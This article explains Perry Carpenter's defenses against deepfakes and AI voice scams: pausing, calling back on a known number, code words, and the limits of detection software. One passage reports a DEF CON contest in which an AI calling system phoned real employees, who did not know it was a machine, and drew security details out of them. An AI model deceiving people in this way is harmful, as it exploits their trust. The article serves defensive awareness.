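# Perry Carpenter's recommended defenses against deepfakes and AI-driven manipulation

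## Who is Perry Carpenter, and what threat are these defenses meant for?

Perry Carpenter is a security author and the Chief Deception Strategist at KnowBe4, a company that sells security awareness training, which teaches and tests staff so that they recognize, resist and report attempts to manipulate them. Carpenter argues that people should notice what a video, voice or image makes them feel, ask what its sender wants, and confirm any request through another channel, rather than try to judge whether it is real. He offers this advice to households, which may face a frightening phone call or a political video, and to companies, which may receive an instruction to move money.

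Carpenter began as a programmer and then moved into security. He told Fowler (2026), in *Perry Carpenter KB4-CON 2026 Q&A*, that about 25 years ago he realized attackers kept exploiting people however much companies spent on technology. He says he has no formal training in psychology, but he has read widely on the subject and taken classes in theatrical hypnosis and pickpocketing, which he regards as exercises in managing attention. According to *Reality Hijacked*, the slides of a 2024 talk by Carpenter, he led security work at Fidelity Information Services, Alltel and Wal-Mart. He then joined Gartner, a research and advisory firm, where he led research on security awareness, security culture and phishing prevention, according to his official KnowBe4 biography. He wrote *Transformational Security Awareness* and, with Kai Roer, *The Security Culture Playbook*. His book on deepfakes, *FAIK*,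 came out in October 2024.

Carpenter's employer, KnowBe4, profits when companies follow his advice to train their staff, but earns nothing from other advice, such as hanging up and calling back on a known number. The company counts more than 70,000 organizations as customers and sells them training, simulated phishing and, more recently, a tool for making practice deepfakes of their own executives.

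### Deepfakes, cloned voices and scam calls

Carpenter's subject is social engineering, manipulating people rather than breaking into systems to obtain money, access or information. Phishing emails are the most familiar kind. Vishing is social engineering by phone or voice message. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Attackers can add deepfakes to almost any older scam.

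Carpenter sometimes uses "deepfake" more loosely, for any media that a machine has generated or heavily altered. In *Deepfake Attacks, Voice Cloning, and Why AI Social Engineering Works*, an interview at the turn of 2026 on the security podcast Cyber Crime Junkies, he noted that security professionals usually mean the deceptive kind, though the technology has honest uses, such as presenting a newsreader in other languages. Someone else could use it to fake statements by the same newsreader, so for Carpenter the harm lies in the intent.

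Voice cloning is the use of AI to imitate a person's voice from a recorded sample. Carpenter told the podcast that some systems can reproduce the tone and texture of a voice from four seconds of speech. Capturing rhythm, word choice and small hesitations takes about 30 seconds to a few minutes. Beyond that, more audio adds little, and he often prefers a clone made from two minutes of audio to one made from three hours. Jessica Barker, a co-founder of the security firm Cygenta, put the minimum at 5 to 12 seconds, according to Page (2026) in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise*. A voicemail greeting may be long enough. Barker also said that attackers use cloned voices more than fake video, which they tend to keep for specific, valuable targets.

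### The exploitation zone

Carpenter explains the growth of these attacks with a graph he adapted from Astro Teller, who runs X, the experimental laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Teller plotted the rate of change of technology and of human adaptability over time. The technology line rises ever more steeply and eventually overtakes the adaptability line, which climbs slowly. Carpenter calls the widening gap after that point the exploitation zone.

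He presented the idea in March 2025 to an advisory committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In his prepared remarks, *AI, Deepfakes, and the Future of Financial Deception* (Carpenter, 2025), he wrote that criminals in this zone exploit people's ignorance of what the technology can do, their emotions, and weak technical controls. He considered investors especially exposed because financial decisions are emotional and the sums are large.

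The diagram illustrates an idea and plots no data. Human adaptability has no unit of measurement, so nobody can check whether the gap is widening as fast as Carpenter says. His more concrete claim is that work that once took the resources of a state now takes a few subscriptions at about $20 a month. He told the committee that the gap will always exist, and that the amount of harm depends on how well people recognize and manage it.

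### Money and minds

Carpenter says nearly all deception aims at either money or minds. Scams aimed at money include live calls in which fraudsters use an executive's cloned face and voice to persuade an employee to transfer funds. One such scam in Hong Kong in early 2024 cost $25 million. Others include romance scams and "pig butchering", in which a fraudster builds a relationship with the victim before steering them into a bogus investment. Carpenter argues that AI changes the economics of these scams because one operation can keep thousands of personalized conversations going at once.

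As an example of an attack on minds, Carpenter described to the SEC a fake statement by the chair of the Federal Reserve announcing an emergency rate rise, with markets reacting before anyone could correct it. Bots can also fabricate a consensus about a company's shares. He borrowed another example from Rachel Tobac, a social engineering expert, in which quite bland AI videos of long queues at cash machines set off a bank run. He also warned of the "liar's dividend", which is liars' ability to dismiss genuine recordings as fake once everyone knows deepfakes exist. He told Fowler that if people came to disbelieve media in general, they would accept whichever videos suited them, real or fake, and reject the rest, rather than become more careful.

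The two categories overlap, since the person who fakes the Federal Reserve statement may well have already bet on the market's reaction. But they call for different defenses, and Carpenter's advice has to cover both. A fraudster after money eventually has to ask for something, and the target can check that request with the person who supposedly made it. A propagandist may want only belief, or a share on social media. In that case the viewer has nobody to call back and has to rely on checking sources and noticing their own reaction.

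### Why the story matters more than the file

Carpenter's defenses rest on the premise that a fake gets its power from the story around it, the authority of the supposed sender, or something the audience already believes. He told Cyber Crime Junkies that a video or audio clip means little until someone places it within a story. If an employee is told to watch a video message in an email that seems to come from the chief executive, much of the persuasion has happened before the video starts.

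A story can also excuse a poor fake. Carpenter pointed out to Fowler that everyone has been on video calls with frozen pictures and bad sound, so a caller can explain away the glitches by complaining about the hotel Wi-Fi.

In an article in *The Deceptive Media Era*, Carpenter uses two cases to show why he thinks "real or fake?" is the wrong question. In 2019, as he tells it, Turning Point Media circulated a photograph of empty grocery shelves as a warning against socialism. The photograph was real, so software that looked for AI would have had nothing to find, but it had been taken in Japan after the 2011 earthquake and cropped to remove any sign of the place or date. During Hurricane Helene, an AI-generated image of a girl with a puppy spread online. When people who had shared it learned that it was synthetic, they often replied that this did not matter, because it stood for something they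 believed was true.

Carpenter therefore recommends that people ask whether media is deceptive. In practice, they would ask what it makes them feel, and then what it is meant to make them do or believe.

The premise is slightly overstated for cloned voices. A parent who hears what sounds like their own child crying needs very little story to be convinced, because much of the authority that Carpenter places outside the file comes from the voice itself. But his defenses depend only on a weaker claim, that an attacker has to attach some request or message to the fake, which the target can examine without settling whether the voice is genuine.

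### The DEF CON contest

Carpenter has also tested how attackers could use AI. In August 2024, he and Lisa Flynn, a human systems engineer, entered an AI calling system in a vishing contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organizers named it the John Henry Competition, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. Carpenter and Flynn competed against JC Carruthers and Stephanie "Snow" Carruthers, experienced social engineers who also run the conference's regular vishing contest. IBM, where Stephanie Carruthers works, later released a podcast episode about the match, *John Henry vs. the chatbot*.

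In the regular contest, as McKay describes it in *DEF CON’s ‘vishing’ competition shows off social engineering tricks*, contestants sit in a soundproof booth and telephone employees of real organizations, who do not know about the contest. They score by getting answers to questions about security, such as how staff lock up at night or which antivirus software they use. Contestants may not ask for passwords, frighten the person they call, or pose as the police.

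Each side in the John Henry match had 22 minutes. According to Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, the AI system achieved 17 objectives and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450. The humans averaged 125 points per objective and the AI about 85. Carpenter attributed the difference to the humans' pretext, the invented reason for their call, which got them the most valuable answers at the start. He wrote that the pretext, not greater trust in humans, explained the result. A later AI system could also use a better pretext.

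Seven months later he told the SEC that he had "proved" such bots to be "just as effective (if not more effective) as seasoned social engineers". His prepared remarks omit the result, which McKay reported as a narrow human win. The score supports rough parity, and the machine completed more objectives, but a single match with 22 minutes per team is too little evidence to say "proved".

Carpenter's claim that the people called had no idea they were talking to a machine is even weaker. The organizers do not contact or debrief the targets after their contests, to protect them from repercussions at work, so the claim seems to rest on how people sounded on the phone. Carpenter also wrote that the system passed a Turing test, but it did not pass one in the usual sense, because the judge in such a test knows that one of the parties may be a machine, and these employees had no reason to suspect it.

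AI would be worrying even if it only matched human scammers. JC Carruthers told McKay that AI lets scammers work at scale without call center staff, and that investigators can find and shut down call centers because they have physical premises. The contest is also more than two years old, and the models available to attackers have improved a great deal since.

### How common the attacks are

The most widely quoted figures come from Gartner, Carpenter's former employer. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025 and found that 62% of their organizations had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous 12 months. That figure includes both fake callers who approached employees and attempts to fool automated face and voice checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Deepfake Attacks Hit Two-Thirds of Businesses*. In the highlights of its London security conference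 that September, Gartner (2025) described the same 62% as organizations with "at least one minor incident".

A year later, Gartner surveyed 297 chief information security officers (CISOs) or their equivalents. Gibson (2026) reported in *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* that 41% had seen at least one social engineering incident involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and 36% had seen one on a video call.

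The 62% and 41% figures in these surveys can't be compared, because the 41% counts only audio calls. Page repeats the 41% without mentioning audio calls, as if it covered every kind of deepfake. The comparable results for 2025 were 43% for audio calls and 37% for video calls, according to Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025), while IT Pro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* gave 44% and 36%. With either set of figures, the change over the year is at most three points. Each survey had about 300 respondents, so chance could move a result by about five points, and the surveys therefore show neither a rise nor a fall.

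The 41% describes exposure to deepfakes rather than damage from them. Hinton (2026) points out in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call* that Gartner counted attempts that staff caught together with attempts that worked, although the headline of Kobie (2026), *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, suggests that the attacks succeeded. The figure may also be too low, since a security chief cannot report a fake that nobody noticed. Email remains the more common route, with 79% of the same CISOs reporting at least one incident of phishing or related email fraud.

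Carpenter chose his numbers for the SEC less carefully. He cited a Deloitte finding that 25.9% of executives said their organizations had experienced a deepfake incident, and a study finding that 92% of companies had lost money to one. Losses can hardly be more than three times as common as incidents. The 92% is also well above the share of organizations that reported any deepfake attack to Gartner, harmful or not. Gartner's figures are safer to rely on, and they show that a large minority of organizations have encountered a deepfake on a call and that most attackers still use older methods as well.

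Against this threat Carpenter recommends a handful of defenses, most of them older than deepfakes:

- Pause before acting on anything that provokes a strong emotion. This is the opening step of his four-step FAIK framework.
- Verify the request through a separate channel that you choose and already trust, which security professionals call out-of-band verification.
- Agree on a code word in advance, or ask a question that only the real person should be able to answer.
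- Train staff, with practice attacks as well as lessons.
- Build a security culture, meaning shared ideas, customs and behavior, in which checking a request is normal even when it seems to come from the boss.
- Treat detectors, the software that estimates whether AI made or altered a piece of media, as a secondary aid.

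## Why does Carpenter not rely on detection software or visible flaws?

Carpenter used to teach people to look for tells, which are visible or audible flaws that might give a deepfake away. In a January 2025 blog post, *Tips for Detecting Real-time Deepfakes*, he suggested asking the caller on a suspicious video call to turn their head to the side, pass a hand in front of their face, or stick out their tongue. The face-swapping software of the time laid a digital mask over the caller's real face. The mask tended to distort in profile and show through a hand, and it often had no tongue. Carpenter also suggested checking whether the lips and voice stayed out of sync throughout the call, since ordinary lag comes and goes.

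He based the tests on his own experiments and gave no figures for how often they worked. He warned that "absence of a tell does not mean that something is not a deepfake", and predicted that visual checks would become less reliable. Carpenter (2025) taught the same tests in another article that year, for the website Corporate Compliance Insights, and added flat delivery and awkward pauses as signs of a cloned voice.

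By early 2026, Carpenter seldom taught people to look for flaws in deepfakes. In a webinar by his employer, KnowBe4, *Deepfake Detection & Defense Training for Organizations* (2026), he said that many people still expect extra fingers or emotionless voices, but that those flaws have gone. Later in the webinar, however, KnowBe4 product manager Chris Littlefield pointed out small flaws around the mouth and teeth of a demonstration deepfake and suggested that customers could train staff to spot them.

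### Why he stopped teaching tells

The simplest reason is that deepfake tools keep improving. Carpenter told Cyber Crime Junkies that many deepfakes had become passable by about mid-2024, and that the obvious ones mostly came from people who were lazy or did not know about better software. He works with audio and can still hear a certain quality in voices from Sora and Veo, the video generators of OpenAI and Google, but he expects it to disappear. He hesitates to mention specific flaws because they may be gone within a month.

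Real videos can have the same flaws as deepfakes. A poor connection drops frames, a camera that blurs the background can distort the faces in it, and some people blink oddly.

Many fakes are also mostly real footage. To make a re-lip-synced video, someone takes an existing recording, replaces the words and alters the mouth to match, so the blinking is the person's own. Carpenter has noticed that people who learn a clip is fake often call it obvious and point to something like the blinking. He thinks they are comforting themselves with the idea that they will always see something wrong.

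Visible flaws are therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a video is fake. Failing a live test is more informative than a frozen picture, because bad Wi-Fi can freeze a picture but cannot make a mask show through a hand. Carpenter told Fowler in May 2026 that live face replacement still had some glitches, so his old tests may still expose a poor fake, but passing them proves very little.

### The Catherine Connolly deepfake

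Carpenter's best example is a deepfake of Catherine Connolly that circulated in October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, in which she was the frontrunner and eventual winner. In the video, a newsreader announces that Connolly has withdrawn. Connolly appears to confirm it at a campaign event while a supporter protests, and a reporter in the street explains that Friday's vote is cancelled and that her opponent, Heather Humphreys, will win automatically. The maker re-lip-synced at least three pieces of real footage and cut them together like a news report.

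Carpenter pointed out two flaws in the video when he played it in the KnowBe4 webinar. The supporter's voice sounds too close and too clear for someone in a crowd, but several microphones are visible, and one might have been near the supporter. The background noise behind the reporter also changes as he speaks, as if someone had joined separate recordings, though a live link with noise-canceling technology might also cause this.

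Carpenter may give these flaws too little weight. He excuses each one separately, but two odd sounds in one clip are stronger evidence than either alone, and in January 2025 he had advised people to look for a combination of red flags. However, he already knew the video was fake and had a trained ear. A voter watching on a phone had little chance of noticing either sound, but could have checked with any other news outlet whether the election was going ahead.

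### How well people tell real from fake

Experiments mostly support Carpenter's doubts about human judgment. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers silent five-second clips of one person speaking, some real and some made by seven recent video generators. The volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 76% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes.

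The volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes, which the researchers call barely above chance. That slightly understates how well they did. They wrongly called 24% of the real clips fake, so they were about twice as likely to answer "fake" when a clip really was fake. Averaged over real and fake clips, they were right about 64% of the time. However, they couldn't tell the most convincing generator's fakes from real clips. They caught 25.2% of those fakes, about the same as their rate of false alarms on real clips. In another set of clips, they caught 45.3% of the fakes made with one lip-syncing tool.

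Longer clips with sound might have given the volunteers more clues, particularly from lip-syncing. But the volunteers knew they were sorting real from fake, whereas someone answering a call from the boss has no such warning.

Software did much better than the volunteers on the generator that fooled them. Given one of its fakes and a real clip, three of the detectors rated the fake as more suspicious about 80% to 84% of the time. They must have used traces that people cannot see, so the argument against looking for flaws by eye does not necessarily apply to detectors.

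### Carpenter's tests of detectors

Carpenter's case against detection software began with his own tests. In March 2025 he announced on Bluesky that he had tested five detection services and all had failed. He later told Cyber Crime Junkies that he had repeated the tests and every tool had made errors. The tools passed fakes as real, including some he had meant to be obvious, and labeled real recordings as fake. Online dating platforms were already using some of these tools. In the 2026 webinar he said many detectors had "coin toss accuracy".

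The trials are good evidence that the tools make mistakes, even on material that Carpenter did not design to fool them. They cannot establish an accuracy of 50%, because he does not say in these accounts how many clips he tested, and he made some of the fakes specifically to defeat the software. He also withheld some vendors' names to avoid shaming them, so outsiders cannot repeat the full comparison or tell how reputable the tools were.

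### Independent tests of detectors

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, using videos, recordings and images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. One measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Freely available detectors had scored 0.87 to 1.00 on older test sets but scored only 0.43 to 0.63 on this one.

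The best commercial detectors were right about 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio. These results are well above chance, on material that users had often been unable to judge themselves. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label difficult recordings. Chandra and colleagues estimated that trained human analysts were at least 90% accurate, but they inferred this from how often the analysts agreed with one another, which doesn't prove that the analysts were right.

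Other tests also found that results depend heavily on the tool and the material. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports in *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025) that it and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea assessed 16 leading detectors and found none reliable on real-world deepfakes. ACS's *Deepfake detectors don't work in the real world* puts their average detection rate at around 55%, close to Carpenter's coin toss. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Purdue University researchers found that paid tools beat free ones on political deepfakes but that all of them struggled, especially with video.

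In early 2026, Thompson tested over a dozen detectors and chatbots with more than 1,000 scans for the New York Times article *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* The tools handled simple fakes and audio fairly well, but most missed AI edits to real photographs. They were better at recognizing real images than fake ones. Even so, when NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave five tools 15 real images in 2026, one tool flagged six of them as AI-generated, while two made no mistakes.

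Detection software struggles most with the newest video generators. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) covers seven traditional detectors, set to wrongly flag 5% of real videos. On average, they caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, which is about what software would catch by flagging 5% of videos at random.

### The arms race

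Carpenter expects detectors to stay behind attackers. He told Fowler that the companies making detectors have a noble goal, but that their tools will probably never be 100% accurate because people will find a way around each one. He is "not going to rely on" such tools. On the podcast he was slightly more hopeful, saying that attackers with the newest technology will keep their advantage but detectors may catch the many who use cheap and common tools.

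Attackers adapt, which is a better reason not to rely on detection software than the fact that it sometimes fails, as every defense does. A detector's accuracy on a fixed set of clips is a poor guide to its accuracy against people who are trying to beat it or who have switched to a generator that is new to it.

Detection researchers reply that defenders can adapt too. Most of the failures above came from detectors trained on old fakes. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best of their nine detectors on clips from one recent generator. Its AUC rose from between 0.67 and 0.88 to at least 0.93 on three commercial generators it had not trained on. But it stayed near 0.70 on a fourth, and training on a different generator lowered the average AUC.

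Miyachi and Uys (2026) make the strongest case for constant retraining in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. Both work for BitMind, which sells the detector they tested. The detector draws on a permanent competition in which some participants generate fakes and others build software to catch them. New generators enter within hours. Newer versions of the detector raised the AUC from 0.864 to 0.936 on videos from generators that an older version had never trained on.

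BitMind's detector also scored 0.822 on the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, against 0.79 for the best commercial product in the original test. That is a modest gain for software about 16 months newer. Miyachi and Uys also report that when they allowed false alarms on only 1% of real videos, the detector caught just 24% of the fakes.

### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

False alarms matter so much because most calls and messages are genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company scans 10,000 genuine video messages and 10 fakes in a month. Its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine messages, which would make it better than most of the detectors above. It catches 9 fakes and flags 500 genuine messages, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms point to a real deepfake. Employees who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

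A stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more fakes. Scanning only a small group of suspicious messages helps far more. The table applies BitMind's 24% and 1% to the same invented month, then shows the original detector scanning only unusual payment requests.

| What the company scans | Genuine messages | Fakes | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
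| Every video message | 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Every video message, stricter setting | 10,000 | 10 | 2.4 on average | 100 | 2.3% |
| Only unusual payment requests | 100 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 64% |

A single accuracy figure does not show whether a detector can tell real images from fakes. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake. Software that called every image fake would have been 79% accurate on that set. Commercial services did best overall, but some otherwise strong detectors came with a badly chosen threshold for calling an image fake. A buyer therefore needs to know how many fakes a product catches and how many false alarms it raises at the setting the company will use.

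### Long live calls and watermarks

Carpenter makes an exception for long live video calls, such as job interviews. Software can combine several checks on these calls: whether the voice matches a known voiceprint, how frames drop, whether the sound fits the room, and whether the face shows signs of blood flow. A live fake has to pass every check for the whole call, whereas a forger can polish a recorded clip before sending it. Even then, Carpenter considers the result "a good data point" but not conclusive.

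Carpenter told Cyber Crime Junkies that companies do better when they concentrate on detecting deepfakes in one or two formats than when they try to catch every kind. Images, voices, videos and text carry different traces, and a recorded file differs from a live stream. A detector for one video-calling service can learn what ordinary calls on it look like, including poor-quality ones. Carpenter's reasoning is plausible, but benchmarks built from recorded clips cannot confirm it.

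Carpenter also advises never relying on watermarks, the marks that some AI companies embed in their output, either visibly or in the data. People can remove them, so a missing watermark does not show that a video is real. Deshmukh and colleagues add that watermarking is voluntary, so it offers no protection against generators whose makers choose not to use it.

Yet in March 2025 Carpenter had urged the SEC to encourage watermarks, digital signatures or blockchain-based verification for companies' financial disclosures and earnings calls. This advice is easier to reconcile with his decision not to rely on detection software for signatures than for watermarks. A forger gains by removing a watermark that identifies a video as AI-generated, but gains nothing by removing a company's signature from a genuine recording, provided that investors expect a signature and check for it.

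### The recommendation to the SEC

In the same statement, Carpenter asked that financial institutions be required to adopt deepfake detection, behavioral analysis, and monitoring for unusual high-value transactions. He acknowledged that the tools were imperfect but wrote that "we can't wait for perfect". Thirteen days later, he announced that five detectors had failed his test.

An organization can use detection software as one layer of defense without relying on it, as long as a clean result never replaces another check. For example, a bank can hold a payment and investigate if the software flags the request. If the software finds nothing, an employee should still confirm the request through a separate channel before paying.

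Monitoring transactions is a stronger part of the proposal than requiring deepfake detection, because a transfer to an unfamiliar account is unusual whether or not the voice that requested it was real. Carpenter did not propose a minimum share of fakes that a detection tool must catch or a limit on false alarms, so a bank could have complied by buying a detector that did no better than the five he had tested.

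## What should a person do when a message or call might be fake?

Carpenter's main advice to individuals is a four-step routine called the FAIK framework. It starts with the recipient's emotional reaction and ends with confirming the claim or request through another channel. The last step matters most if a message or call asks for money, passwords or private information. It then means ending the contact and reaching the supposed sender on a number the recipient already has.

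### The FAIK framework

The framework shares its name with Carpenter's book but does not appear in it. He devised it afterwards, as he explained in a late 2024 interview, Cyber Crime Junkies' *Perry Carpenter's New Book Maps Every Way Deepfakes Attack You*. The steps are:

1. Freeze and feel. Stop before you reply, pay or share, and name the emotion you are feeling.
2. Analyze the narrative. Work out what story the message tells, which emotions it plays on, and what its sender might want.
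3. Investigate claims and sources. Find out where the message came from, whether reliable news outlets report the same thing, and which details you can check.
4. Know, confirm and keep vigilant. Act only on what you have confirmed, and stay alert afterwards.

KnowBe4's *FAIK Everything*, an outline of one of Carpenter's training sessions, lists urgency, hope, fear and anger as emotions to watch for. Feeling flattered is as much a reason to stop as feeling frightened. In a demonstration deepfake that KnowBe4 showed in its 2026 webinar, a manager thanks an employee for remarkable dedication, hints at a special opportunity and asks for a private phone call.

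Fear also makes a fake voice harder to recognize. Carpenter told Cyber Crime Junkies that people rarely hear their friends in real terror, so they assume anything odd in the voice comes from distress. Naming the fear may remind the listener that this is a bad time to judge the voice, though it won't make judging it any easier.

Carpenter thinks the first step is worth taking even if the person does nothing else. On social media, someone who stops and scrolls on avoids spreading a false post by sharing it or leaving an angry comment. But a parent who hears a child sobbing on the phone cannot just ignore the call, or easily research the story while a stranger is shouting instructions. On a live call, it makes more sense to go straight from the first step to the last. At work, Carpenter also wants employees to leave the investigation to the security team.

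The SANS Institute (2025), a security training organization, similarly tells readers in a newsletter that the stronger a message's emotional pull, the more likely it is to be an attack. It cites no study for this, and real emergencies are frightening too. A strong emotional reaction is therefore a good reason to check a message but weak evidence that it is fake.

A more serious weakness is that some frauds provoke hardly any emotion. A supplier's polite email giving new bank details may feel routine, so a person who waits to feel fear or excitement will never reach the second step. Any request for money, passwords, secrecy or a change of bank details deserves a check, however calm the recipient feels.

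### From "is it real?" to "what does it want?"

In January 2025, Carpenter published four questions to ask about any piece of media: why am I seeing this, who created it, what is the intent, and what emotions are they tapping into? In an article for Corporate Compliance Insights, he also suggested checking whether the content fits the person's known behavior and where they were at the time. When he spoke to Cyber Crime Junkies around the start of 2026, he had cut the list to two questions, one about the viewer's feelings and one about the sender's aim.

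The four questions cover roughly the first three steps of the FAIK framework. The second also asks whether the reader can verify the source, but none covers confirming a request through a separate channel, which the same post recommends elsewhere. The framework ends with confirmation, so it is the more complete guide for someone who receives a request.

The questions work best on posts and videos. Asking why the genuine photograph of empty shelves was circulating, and where it came from, could have exposed the deception. Carpenter's "Four Horsemen of Online Vulnerability" are weaknesses that deceivers exploit: confirmation bias (people's readiness to accept whatever fits their existing beliefs), strong emotion, ignorance of what technology can do, and people who set out to sow discord. Because of confirmation bias, a post that flatters the reader's politics needs the same questions as one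 that offends them.

For phone calls, Carpenter's advice changes less than his slogan suggests. A parent whose child seems to be calling from jail still urgently needs to know whether the call is real. He advises finding out by contacting the child rather than by listening harder to the voice.

### Calling back on a known number

Out-of-band verification is simple. The recipient hangs up, finds the supposed caller's number in their own contacts or the company directory, and calls it. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* advises doing this even if the caller begs them to stay on the line. It can be even easier in a small office. Carpenter gives the example of a ten-person company where John gets a call, seemingly from Bob, asking for a $10,000 transfer. John can walk over to Bob's office or call him at home.

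The recipient has to choose the channel for checking a request, because one supplied by the caller may lead back to the fraudster. In KnowBe4's demonstration, the fake manager asks the employee to call "at this number". Calling it would not verify anything. Caller ID is also unreliable, since callers can fake the number it displays. *Deepfake Defense* (2025), a guide from the security firm IOActive, therefore tells employees to call the directory number and never the one that called them. The firm has used cloned voices to test a client's staff.

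Moving to another app at the caller's suggestion is no safer. Carpenter told the KnowBe4 webinar that people impersonating American officials often begin with a text or email and then invite the target to Signal or WhatsApp. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests switching to video as an extra check, because a scammer is less likely to have prepared both a fake voice and a fake face. It adds that people should still ask for a safe word, which is wise because video can be faked live too. News 6's *A deepfake skin suit* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, Carpenter made a fake video of the television anchor Matt Austin from Austin's Instagram posts in about 45 minutes, then appeared live with Austin's face.

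Two American families discovered that kidnapping calls were fake by reaching the child another way. Jennifer DeStefano, who later testified to a Senate subcommittee, heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter and received a ransom demand before she learned that the girl was safe on a ski trip. In September 2025 Elizabeth Benz, a mother in Buffalo, New York, heard what sounded like her son sobbing that his friend was dead. A man then came on the line and threatened to kill her son too unless she brought $7,500 to a Walmart parking lot. *The secret codewords that scammers hate* (Germain, 2026) reports that the man kept this up for 20 minutes before her other son reached his brother, who was at a football game. A frightened parent may not dare to hang up, but someone else in the house can call the child.

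Voicemail makes a callback even more important. Carpenter described a case at the cybersecurity company Darktrace that he said was first reported in October 2025. He said that during a takeover of the company, while the chief executive was in a meeting, staff received voicemails in her cloned voice without their phones ringing. When she heard the recordings afterward, she thought they sounded just like her. Carpenter does not say whether anyone did what the messages asked.

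Carpenter explained that marketing companies sell "ringless voicemail", which places a recording directly in many people's voicemail inboxes. An attacker who uses it avoids the hardest part of a live deepfake, which is keeping up a conversation and answering awkward questions. The recipient can't ask a recording for a code word, so the main remaining check is to contact the supposed sender.

A callback can still fail if fraudsters have set up call forwarding. Verizon's *Keeping Scammers Out of Bank Communications*, a marketing paper for the company's voice security services, describes a former White House science adviser who lost more than $600,000. After an alert appeared on her computer, she called a fake Microsoft helpline, and the fraudsters told her to call the number on the back of her bank card. She thought this was safe because she was dialing a known number herself, but the fraudsters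 had secretly set up call forwarding, which let them intercept calls from her credit union. The paper also describes how fraudsters persuaded the television host Andy Cohen to enter codes that sent his bank's calls to them.

These cases are a reason never to enter codes at a caller's request, and to use a different phone or visit a branch when a large sum is at stake. The person being contacted may also not answer, as the Darktrace chief executive might not have during her meeting. The request is then unconfirmed, and the recipient should wait to act on it or try someone who is with that person.

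### Code words and shared-knowledge questions

A code word helps when a callback is impossible, for example when a child seems to be calling from a stranger's phone after losing their own. The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends a word or phrase that an outsider could not guess, which rules out birthdays and pet names. Each family or team needs its own word. Members should share it in person or through an encrypted channel, can store it in a password manager, and should change it if anyone posts even a hint of it online.

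People also have to remember their code word. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies audio deepfakes, has one with his wife. He advises couples and families to ask each other for theirs occasionally, because a word they seldom need is easy to forget. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, he said the idea is simple and hard for a scammer to get around, if people have "the clarity of mind to remember to ask".

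Panic is therefore a bigger problem than forgetting the word. DeStefano testified that people have probably never stopped a desperate relative to check their identity. Rehearsal should also cover this awkward moment, with one person playing a relative in trouble and the other interrupting to ask for the word.

Code words can also leak. When a Scientific American editor proposed a question that only her family could answer, a relative immediately typed the answer into the group chat. The family then suggested other memories and private jokes, but several members could not remember some of them.

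A code that changes each time avoids much of this trouble. Another editor and his brother linked their authenticator apps to the same account, so their phones show the same six-digit number. One reads the first three digits aloud and the other replies with the last three. For workplaces, IOActive suggests sending the caller a short code over the company's chat system and asking them to read it back. This fails if the attacker has also taken over the real person's chat account, but there is no permanent secret to leak.

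Carpenter has become less enthusiastic about code words. In 2024 he suggested that families agree on one, or ask for the secret ingredient in grandma's chili recipe. On a video call, he said, they could also ask the person to hold a finger to their nose. Around the start of 2026 he acknowledged to Cyber Crime Junkies that code words sound good but feel weird in many situations. He put more weight on the underlying principle that two people who know each other share knowledge an impostor lacks. Asking about a past conversation uses the same principle and needs no preparation.

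The best verification questions concern something recent that the two people discussed privately and never wrote down. A family recipe may be on someone's Facebook page, and a criminal who has been reading an executive's email may know about last week's meeting. A genuine caller may forget the answer, so a wrong answer should lead to a callback rather than an accusation. A correct answer is not enough to justify a large payment, and IOActive advises companies not to accept knowledge questions at all when resetting the accounts of administrators or people who approve payments.

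Neither Scientific American nor the National Cybersecurity Alliance cites a controlled study of code words. Such a study would need to measure how often people under pressure remember to ask for the word, and how often impostors talk their way out of answering. Support for code words comes from sound reasoning and individual stories. Callbacks have the advantage of not requiring anyone to remember a secret.

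### The Hong Kong and Ferrari cases

The $25 million fraud in Hong Kong shows how a convincing call can lead someone to dismiss a correct suspicion. Fortune (2024) reported that the victim was the engineering and design firm Arup. In January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about secret transactions, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, he first suspected phishing but put his doubts aside after a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. Police told the public broadcaster RTHK (2024) that he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only when he later spoke to head office.

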